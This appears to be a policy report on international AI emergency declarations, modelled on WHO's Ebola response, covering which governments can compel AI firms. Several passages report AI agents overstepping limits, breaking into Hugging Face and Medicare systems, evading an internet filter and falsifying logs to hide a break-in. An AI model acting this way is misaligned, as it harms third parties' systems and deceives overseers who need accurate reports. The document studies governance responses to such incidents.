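IATA, the airlines' association, encouraged airlines to keep flying, but only as far as their own safety assessments and government guidance allowed. An airline that wanted to stop could easily do so within those terms. WHO had asked states to restrain the airlines, and IATA also wrote that the main responsibility for emergency measures lay with states.

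### What airlines did in 2026

Uganda Airlines stopped its flights between Entebbe and Kinshasa on 23 May, the day after WHO issued its recommendations. The airline called this a precaution for passengers, crew and the public, according to Radio Generation's *Uganda Airlines suspends Kinshasa flights as Ebola outbreak escalates in DRC* (2026). The Ugandan state owns the airline and was suspending some cross-border transport at the same time, so the decision was not purely private.

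On 29 May, two days after IATA's guidance, the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its next two flights to Entebbe, although it did not regard Entebbe as an active risk zone. KLM attributed the cancellations to other countries' entry restrictions, which "now also apply to our crew", in a notice quoted in Pulse Uganda's *KLM cancels flights to Uganda, musicians count losses* (2026). Its country manager spoke of a two-week suspension and said that pilots who flew to Uganda would have to isolate for 21 days, according to Nation Media Group's *KLM cancels Uganda flights as Ebola controls disrupt crew movements* (2026).

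Brussels Airlines had the same problem, since its crews could not enter the United States within 21 days of being in the DRC or Uganda. But it made "significant adjustments" to its schedules to keep serving Entebbe, Kinshasa, New York and Washington (Parodi, *KLM cancels Uganda flights due to Ebola restrictions*). In practice, that means keeping the crews who fly to Central Africa off the American routes. An airline with many flights to the region has more reason to do this than one with few.

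Talking to KLM about WHO's advice would therefore have achieved little. KLM seems to have agreed with WHO about the risk, and its flights stopped because of other governments' bans. Those governments could have solved much of the problem by exempting airline crews, as Canada did in its quarantine order. WHO did not ask for such an exemption in its May advice, presumably because it opposed the bans altogether. Asking for one as a fallback might have kept more flights running.

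Governments had much more power over airlines when they wanted to keep people out. On 20 May, an Air France flight from Paris to Detroit diverted to Montreal after a passenger from the DRC had boarded "in error", Parodi reports. In November, Uganda threatened to punish airlines that knowingly carried unauthorised or improperly documented travellers, according to *Ugandan government threatens airlines with sanction in new Ebola guidelines* (Ojara, 2026). IATA supports WHO's advice, but it also helps airlines obey entry rules that go against that advice by listing each country's requirements in its Timatic database.

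### From advice to a firm's decision

For international advice to change what an unwilling firm does, four things must happen:

1. The international body advises states to take a particular step.
2. A state with authority over the firm accepts the advice.
3. That state has a domestic legal power to make the firm act, such as a statute, a licence condition or a contract.
4. The firm complies, or the state enforces the order.

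If the Dutch government had accepted WHO's advice and wanted KLM to keep flying to Entebbe, it would have been stuck at the third step, because European airlines generally decide for themselves which routes outside Europe to serve. The government could have offered a subsidy or chartered an aircraft, but it had no ready power to order the flight. It could probably have stopped KLM's flights under aviation or health law.

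Most regulation forbids an activity or attaches conditions to it, and governments rarely have the power to make a private company offer a service at a loss. This makes WHO's advice to keep traffic moving harder for states to impose on firms than advice to stop an activity would be.

### Does international law oblige states to control firms?

A state is generally not responsible for what a private company does, unless it directs the company or the company exercises public authority. It may still have to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states, a duty international lawyers call due diligence.

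The duty developed mainly through legal cases. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that a private smelter sent into the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that states may not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the court explained that due diligence includes both adopting rules and enforcing them against private operators.

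Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so a state that supervised a company carefully has not breached it merely because harm occurred. The effort required depends on the danger, the state's means, and what the state knew or should have known. A government that had no warning of a company's failure, and no reason to look for one, may have met this duty.

The duty also does not cover every loss a company causes abroad. Uganda had no general right to air service from KLM, so the Netherlands did not breach its duty of due diligence when the flights stopped. A state that let an airline carry known Ebola patients abroad would have a much weaker defence.

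The law is less settled for digital harm. UN members have agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for unlawful cyber operations. Some governments, including the United Kingdom and Israel, have doubted that a binding rule of due diligence exists in this area.

International advice could make the duty more demanding in practice. Once an international body has warned a government about a specific danger and recommended specific precautions, the government can no longer claim that it did not know. The advice would remain non-binding, but a court could use it to judge whether the government had made a reasonable effort.

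### Which states have power over AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are American companies based in San Francisco. The United States can therefore apply its law to them in ways no other country can, but several other states also have some authority over them.

| State | Source of its authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company is based | The company, its managers and its records are there | The government may lack a suitable statute or not want to act |
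| Where its data centres are | The equipment is on the state's territory | The company may be able to move the work elsewhere |
| Where it sells its services | The state can set conditions for access to its market | Training and internal use can continue abroad |
| Where its system causes harm | The harm occurs on the state's territory | Investigators need cooperation to get evidence from abroad |

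A state can often apply its laws to conduct abroad that harms it, but it cannot send its police to search an office in California. It needs help from the American authorities, cooperation from the company, or some local business or assets to act against.

This makes the second step, acceptance by a state, the most uncertain one for AI. Many governments each control part of the aviation network, so an aid worker can fly through Brussels if Paris stops its flights. If the American government rejects advice about an American AI company, no other government can fully take its place.

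### The delay over the Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI program that can carry out a series of tasks by itself) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government only after a delay. Until then, Australia had to rely on its own monitoring to discover what had happened.

An emergency recommendation could not have shortened this delay, because no international body can respond to an incident it has not heard about. The incident might not have justified a declaration anyway. To shorten the delay, an international body would have had to advise states beforehand to make companies report such incidents to the affected government within a fixed time.

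The 24-hour notification rule in the Regulations is an imperfect model for AI incidents. The 24 hours start when a state has assessed an event, so the United States would have no deadline while only OpenAI knew about the access. Reporting only through Washington would also add a step, and OpenAI could reach Australia faster directly if it knew whom to call. Under the Regulations, each state has a contact point that WHO can reach at any time, and a similar list of contacts for AI incidents would be easy to set up.

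Even a good recommendation would have been binding only if the United States had made it a duty for OpenAI, or Australia had made it a duty for companies active in its market. Otherwise, Australia could have used it as a standard for criticising the delay, but could not have prevented the delay with it.

Firms may also lack the information a state wants, or be restricted from sharing it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, points out that the airline on the last leg of a journey may not know where a passenger started, especially if the passenger bought separate tickets, and that European privacy law restricts what airlines may send to foreign governments. IATA has an interest in limiting its members' duties, but these obstacles are real. AI companies' logs may likewise be incomplete or contain customers' private data, so a duty to report should specify which facts companies must report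 first and which can wait.

### The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

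OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that evaded an internet filter during training on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to earlier incidents involving American government websites.

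The companies acted on information that governments did not have at first, and no international body could have decided as quickly which training run to stop. Pausing also meant giving up valuable time in a competitive industry. But each company chose what to stop, for how long, and under what conditions to restart, and neither pause bound any other developer.

A recommendation to states could have helped with these weaknesses by advising governments to check that the work had stopped, have outsiders review the new safeguards before it resumed, and find out whether other developers had the same problem. It could also have given the companies some assurance that their competitors would face similar requests. All of this would have required willing governments, above all the American one. A pause that waited for an international committee to meet would also probably have started later than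 the companies' own.

AI companies also have weaker commercial reasons to stop than airlines do. An airline worried about an outbreak tends to stop flying, because an empty route earns little and a sick pilot costs a great deal. An AI company usually earns more by continuing. The pauses of 2026 followed embarrassing public incidents, and companies may be less cautious when the danger falls mostly on others and nobody outside the company has noticed it.

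### Should an international body address firms directly?

Advising companies directly would be faster and could be more precise. An international body would need to contact only a handful of AI companies, whereas aviation has hundreds of airlines. It could ask for technical steps that a foreign ministry would struggle to pass on correctly. The request would also reach companies whose home governments were slow or hostile.

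One existing model is the *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the guidelines, governments address recommendations directly to companies on matters such as human rights and the environment. Companies have no legal duty to follow them, but participating governments must maintain offices that hear complaints and try to mediate. These offices can publish their conclusions, but they cannot force a company to take part or pay compensation.

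Companies might treat direct advice from an international body as only a suggestion, as KLM could treat IATA's encouragement to keep flying. The body also has no right to enter their buildings or inspect their records. Rivals that agree to pause a product may be accused of restricting the market under competition law. A request from an international body would not necessarily protect them, whereas a government can change its own law or issue an order.

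Working through states provides legal force and a way to check compliance, but only if the state with authority over the company agrees. It may also discourage companies from reporting. A company that expects to be ordered to stop work after a report has much the same reason to stay silent as a government that expects a travel ban. Protecting companies that report promptly and penalizing those that report late would reduce that risk.

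An international body could use both routes at once, sending a technical request to the company and asking its home government to verify the response and use its legal powers if the company refused. It could also publish whether each had agreed. If both refused, other governments could restrict the company's sales within their borders, but they would have little control over what it trained or used internally.

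## What could anyone legally compel in an AI emergency today?

No international body has authority to declare an AI emergency, and only the UN Security Council could issue binding orders about one. But the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and China can suspend AI services offered to its public. The United States has strong emergency powers, but Congress wrote them for wars, sanctions and power cuts, and it is unclear whether they would let the government stop an American company's model. The White House accord of September 2026 and the US–China incident channel are voluntary.

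### Can any international body declare an AI emergency?

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could warn that a type of model was dangerous, but it has no mandate to tell states what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views.

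The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must assess and manage the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, which each party decides for itself. The parties' joint conference can recommend how to apply the treaty but has no power to declare an emergency. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development, but covers tests that could interfere with human rights.

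The government institutes that test advanced AI formed a network in November 2024. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, but not China. The institutes develop testing methods and have run joint tests, so their staff might be the first officials to understand a technical failure. The institutes could warn one another informally, but the network has no legal authority over states or companies.

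The Security Council could treat an AI event as a threat to peace and issue binding orders, if no permanent member used its veto. The World Health Organization (WHO) could also declare an emergency if someone used an AI model to design a pathogen that then spread, under the International Health Regulations, which cover disease of any origin. WHO's advice would then concern patients, travellers and goods, not the model.

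### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

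In an emergency, the Commission would probably start by demanding documents and information from the company. If these were not enough, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could demand access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It could then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market.

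The Act uses the word "request" for these last measures, but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds information or blocks an evaluation.

The Act has no special emergency procedure for models. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can waive this period in urgent cases. No order withdrawing a model seems to be on record, so it is hard to predict how quickly the Commission would use the exception.

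Companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

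The Act's main weakness in an AI emergency is that it regulates only the European market. The Commission could stop a company from offering a model in Europe, but it probably has no power over a model that an American company is still training or uses only internally in the United States. Incidents can occur during training, as one did before OpenAI's pause of September 2026.

Data protection law has so far produced faster orders than AI law. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. A regulator could not easily use the same power against a dangerous model that processed no personal data. But the case shows that a company may comply quickly with an order from a country where it has many users.

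### What American states can demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

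New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. Illinois appears to go further than either state by adding independent audits to incident reporting. Audits could reveal weak safeguards before an emergency, but they would be too slow to help much during one.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage meet that definition. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

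The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard these rules can be to apply. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on whether the deception clause applied. The access to Australia's Medicare portal seems even less likely to be reportable. Even if it were, OpenAI would have had to inform California, not Australia.

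None of the reporting duties lets officials order a developer to switch off a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor has general emergency powers, including the power to commandeer private property, and the legal definition of an emergency mentions cyberterrorism. No governor seems to have used these powers on an AI company.

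The state laws also face federal opposition. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 5 November, the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force that is taking over that work, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

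### What the American government could do

Export controls are the federal power over AI with the best record of use. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which also restricts remote access to chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

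Three days is very fast, although the administration had debated chip limits for much longer. But the rule controls who may obtain or use the hardware, so it would not stop an American company from running a dangerous model in Texas.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from industry and require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders. In October 2023, President Biden used the information power in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without certain restrictions, but did not carry out the threat.

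The power to make AI companies supply a model is therefore untested, unlike the power to collect information from them. Neither power is well suited to making a company stop. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

**Sanctions law** lets the president block transactions once he declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government has often used it against foreign companies, and in 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. A Chinese model would be a plausible target, but the law is a poor fit for a model that an American company built and ran in the United States, and nobody has tested this use.

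**Powers over networks and electricity** could reach a data centre more directly. During a war or the threat of one, the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication. Whether that includes data centres is untested. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders in an electricity emergency. The Energy Department used this power during a winter storm in January 2026 so that grid operators could call on backup generators at data centres. Cutting power to a data centre because of what a model was doing would be a very different use, which a court might not accept.

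Prosecutors and judges have powers too. The new Justice Department task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI but has no new legal powers. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so it fits poorly when a developer's agent breaks into a system without anyone at the company intending it. A judge could, within days, order a company to stop an activity, but only if someone had a legal claim against the company.

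Jay Clayton, head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Those plans could settle which of these powers to try first but could not add to them.

Officials would probably ask the company to stop before ordering it to. A company that depends on government contracts and export licences would have good reasons to agree, even if the government's legal case was weak.

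### What China could do

Chinese regulators have more direct powers over AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, they can inspect companies that offer generative AI to the public, demand explanations of training data and algorithms, and order companies that break the rules to suspend their services. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

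The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. China cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009, before this law existed. There seems to be no public case of China shutting down a network to contain an AI model.

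China's reporting deadlines are also much shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. These rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a network, but not necessarily one that deceived its developer's staff.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

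Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they did not hack other systems. It also promised that an internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

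The accord does not mention emergencies. Reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to tell the government about an incident or to pause a model. A regulator could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but that case would concern the company's statements and would come too late to contain an incident.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for follow-up. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees are supposed to have met by then too. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the White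 House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meetings on time, and it announced no consequence for missing any of the dates.

At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This official judgement of how serious an AI development was had no legal effect. No law specifies who should make such a judgement or what would follow if they found the threat to be immediate and widespread.

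### The US–China incident channel

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". The two countries had already held their first talks that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

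The channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on when to notify each other.

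That first step is a problem for the United States, which seems to have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The federal government could learn of an incident from California or from the company, but companies normally have 15 days to report to California. China's government would often know sooner, at least if the incident involved a network breach.

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more ambitious agenda for the next round of talks in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted China and the US to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. An agreed consequence for failing to report would make the channel much stronger, but it would also require each side to reveal more about its most advanced models.

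After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government explained how this would work or how anyone would check it.

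The next talks on AI were due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public report that they took place or that the channel was working by early December.

### Who can compel what?

| Instrument | Who is bound | What officials can order | How fast | Would an international declaration change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Information, access, risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal | Normally at least ten working days' notice; less if urgent | Not automatically, but it could serve as evidence of risk |
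| EU data protection law | Companies processing personal data of people in the EU | A stop to the processing | About a day in Italy in 2023 | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Incident reports | 72 hours | No |
| US export controls | Exporters of advanced chips and other controlled items | Licences or a halt to exports | Three days in November 2026 | No, but officials could cite it |
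| US Defense Production Act | Companies in the United States | Information; priority for government orders | No fixed time | No |
| US sanctions law | People and companies under US jurisdiction | A halt to transactions with foreign parties | As soon as the president signs an order | It could support his finding of a threat |
| Chinese AI and cybersecurity rules | AI services offered to the public in China; network operators | Inspection, suspension, network restrictions | One to four hours for most incident reports; no fixed time for orders | No |
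| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing | First steps due by 31 December 2026 | No |
| US–China channel | The two governments, politically | Nothing | No published deadline | It could prompt one side to contact the other |

### How could a declaration acquire legal effect?

An international declaration could gain legal force if a national law referred to it. WHO's emergency declarations already work this way in some countries. Brazil's COVID-19 statute did not let the national emergency outlast WHO's, and under American quarantine rules, a WHO declaration is one way to establish a public health emergency.

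A law on AI could use the same technique. A legislature could, for example, let its technology regulator order a developer to pause a model for 14 days if a named international body had declared an AI emergency involving that model. The declaration itself would bind nobody, but it would allow the regulator to act immediately, without proving that there was an emergency. The developer would then have to obey the order or challenge it in court.

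The declaration could also have a smaller role, such as triggering a duty to report incidents within hours instead of days, or allowing inspectors in without the usual notice. As in Brazil, a law could end the government's special powers when the international emergency ends, which might reassure companies that a temporary pause would not become permanent.

California's SB 53 already contains a similar link, but to federal standards rather than an international body's. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, which developers can then follow instead of the state's own. California could amend the law to include international reporting standards. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety plans, so new standards could have some influence even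 without an amendment.

Existing law might let the EU make some use of a declaration. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. The Act does not mention international declarations, but the experts could rely on the evidence behind one.

American courts might object to a law that gave an international body too much control. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, were not binding law in the United States. It warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional problems, because it would hand over Congress's power to legislate. A law that let an American official decide whether to act on a declaration would be safer from this challenge. The quarantine rules work this way, since a WHO declaration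 does not oblige anyone to detain a traveller.

Such a law would also need to define the systems it covered. An executive order of 29 September gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", according to Business Standard. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" their commitments later. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports, but Trump could still veto a bill and has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails.

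A U.S. state could act sooner. A California law that referred to an international declaration would apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, unless Congress or a federal court overrode it.

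## What would a WHO-style AI declaration recommend?

If an international body could declare an AI emergency as the World Health Organization (WHO) declares health emergencies, its advice would probably depend on each state's connection to the AI system. It might ask the developer's home state to make sure the dangerous activity had stopped, states with affected systems to secure them, and all other states to prepare without imposing blanket blocks on AI services. Several people and organisations have proposed parts of such a system, but few have explained what legal effect a declaration would have.

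### Who has proposed what?

The proposal closest to WHO's system comes from Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS). His *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The event must stem from the development, use or malfunction of AI, but a credible suspicion of this would be enough, since governments may have to act before they are certain of the cause. Truby wants the UN to run the system without creating a new agency. According to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from NUS's Centre for International Law, his second article covers a superintelligent AI that escapes human control, and adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with it.

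The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by Chinese and foreign experts, models a joint emergency response on WHO's Emergency Committee. The possible measures include halting deployment, suspending experiments and freezing finance.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding cooperation may become possible only after a crisis. They advise governments to draft agreements now and adopt them when the politics change. They cite a US-led amendment to cut the use of certain greenhouse gases, which was fully drafted years before states agreed on it in 2016. They also want governments to create emergency powers that start automatically under conditions defined in advance, subject to judicial limits.

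In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Woods (2026) would start with expert groups from the G20 countries, even if the United States or China refused to join. She cites the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a flawed but useful framework for sharing information without fear of reprisal. This overstates the protection the IHR provide, since southern African countries faced travel bans after reporting Omicron. A system for AI emergencies would need to give those who report incidents more protection than the IHR have.

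On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called on UN members to explore a new institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). A system could cross such a threshold before it had harmed anyone. The leaders also wanted countries to share reports of serious incidents, but they chose not to ask for a pause in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

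| Proposal | Trigger | Who would act | What would follow | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truby | Severe cross-border harm beyond one country's capacity | A UN system with a named coordinator | Slower high-risk AI services; manual control of infrastructure | Should rest on law, but no stated power to give orders |
| World Internet Conference | Major AI risks | A joint mechanism modelled on WHO's committee | Halts to deployment, experiments or finance | Would need national law |
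| Wilkinson and colleagues | Pre-defined conditions or breached "red lines" | National governments | Data requests, temporary restrictions, contact with other states | Binding within each country |
| Woods | AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats | G20 expert groups, with no formal declaration | Information sharing and crisis management | Basic rules without a new treaty |
| The 22 leaders | Undefined capability thresholds | A possible UN institution | A meeting of governments | None yet |

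At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the American representative opposed a global regulatory body, while China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also proposed common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Neither report on his proposals mentions an emergency declaration.

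Researchers have paid more attention to detecting and reporting incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) focuses on the American government but adds that a country that detects an AI emergency may need to tell others quickly. The most strictly binding plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft treaty for a permanent moratorium on AI development above a limit on computing power. Its emergency plans would therefore supplement a ban already in force.

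### How would the parts of the Regulations carry over?

The trigger could stay close to the definition of a public health emergency of international concern. An AI emergency would be an extraordinary AI event that endangers other states and may need a coordinated response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two possible models, WHO's decision tool and the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. With small changes, WHO's four questions would become:

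- Is the harm serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it affect computer systems or people in other countries?
- Are other governments likely to restrict AI services or equipment because of it?

As in the Regulations, answering yes to two of the questions could require a state to notify the international body. Officials could answer them before they knew exactly why a system had failed.

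Another option is an automatic threshold. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that large banks come under stricter supervision once they pass a set score. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments review their plans when conditions they monitor pass signposts agreed in advance. Automatic thresholds leave less room for lobbying, but regulators can measure a bank's size much more easily than an AI system's ability to evade its controls. A threshold might work better for calling a meeting of experts than for declaring an emergency.

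The body would also need more than one level of alert. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) notes that WHO has been criticized for having only one level and for assessing events opaquely. WHO's members have since added a higher level, but a lower one would probably be more useful for AI. It would let the body ask states to check their systems without calling a limited incident an emergency.

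Choosing expert advisers would be harder than in public health because many people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the developers or their competitors. These people could give evidence without voting on the advice. Government AI safety institutes could supply voting members, although China does not belong to their network. The committee might meet too late, so the head of the body would need the power to act before it meets, as WHO's Director-General did over Ebola in 2026.

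More than one body can declare an emergency. In 2024, Africa CDC declared a continental emergency over mpox before WHO declared a global one, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?*. A regional organisation could likewise act on an AI incident while the UN was deadlocked, but global companies might then receive conflicting advice.

WHO grouped states by distance from the Ebola outbreak. Distance matters little for software, so an AI body would do better to group states by their role in the incident. The state with authority over the developer can take different measures from a state whose hospitals use an affected system. A country could belong to both groups.

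Temporary recommendations under the Regulations last up to three months. That is too long for a system its developer may change within a day, so AI recommendations could expire after two weeks unless the body renewed them. Advice to stop a system would also need a condition for restarting it, such as an outside test. Otherwise the developer could treat the expiry date as permission to restart a system that was still dangerous.

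The duty to report excess measures would carry over most easily. A state that went beyond the advice could have 48 hours to tell the body what it had done and why, and would then have to review the measure. Companies might also cut off services on their own initiative, as airlines did during the Ebola epidemics, so the body should ask states to report large private restrictions too.

### Where does the comparison fail?

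**AI incidents have no agreed measure of spread.** Epidemiologists count cases and estimate how fast they double. Investigators of an AI incident could count agents, copies of a model, or the computers the model had entered, but none of these counts shows how much danger remains. A single agent in a power company's control system could do more harm than hundreds in a test environment.

General incident counts can't show whether a particular incident is spreading. The World Internet Conference's experts cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on an OECD monitor. The figures combine very different problems, including privacy violations and security failures, and depend on how many incidents people notice and report.

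A travel ban can be useful if it delays an epidemic by two weeks, but someone can copy an AI model to another continent before an emergency committee meets. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no one can reliably recall every copy. However, if the model runs only on the developer's computers, the company may be able to stop every copy at once, which no health ministry can do with a virus. An AI body should therefore first ask who still controls the system.

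**Secrecy is sometimes justified.** Scientists generally benefit when a country publishes the genetic sequence of a new virus, but publishing exactly how an AI agent broke into a computer could help others repeat the attack. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and governments may want to hide weaknesses in their networks. An AI body would need to share technical details confidentially while publishing enough evidence for outsiders to judge its advice.

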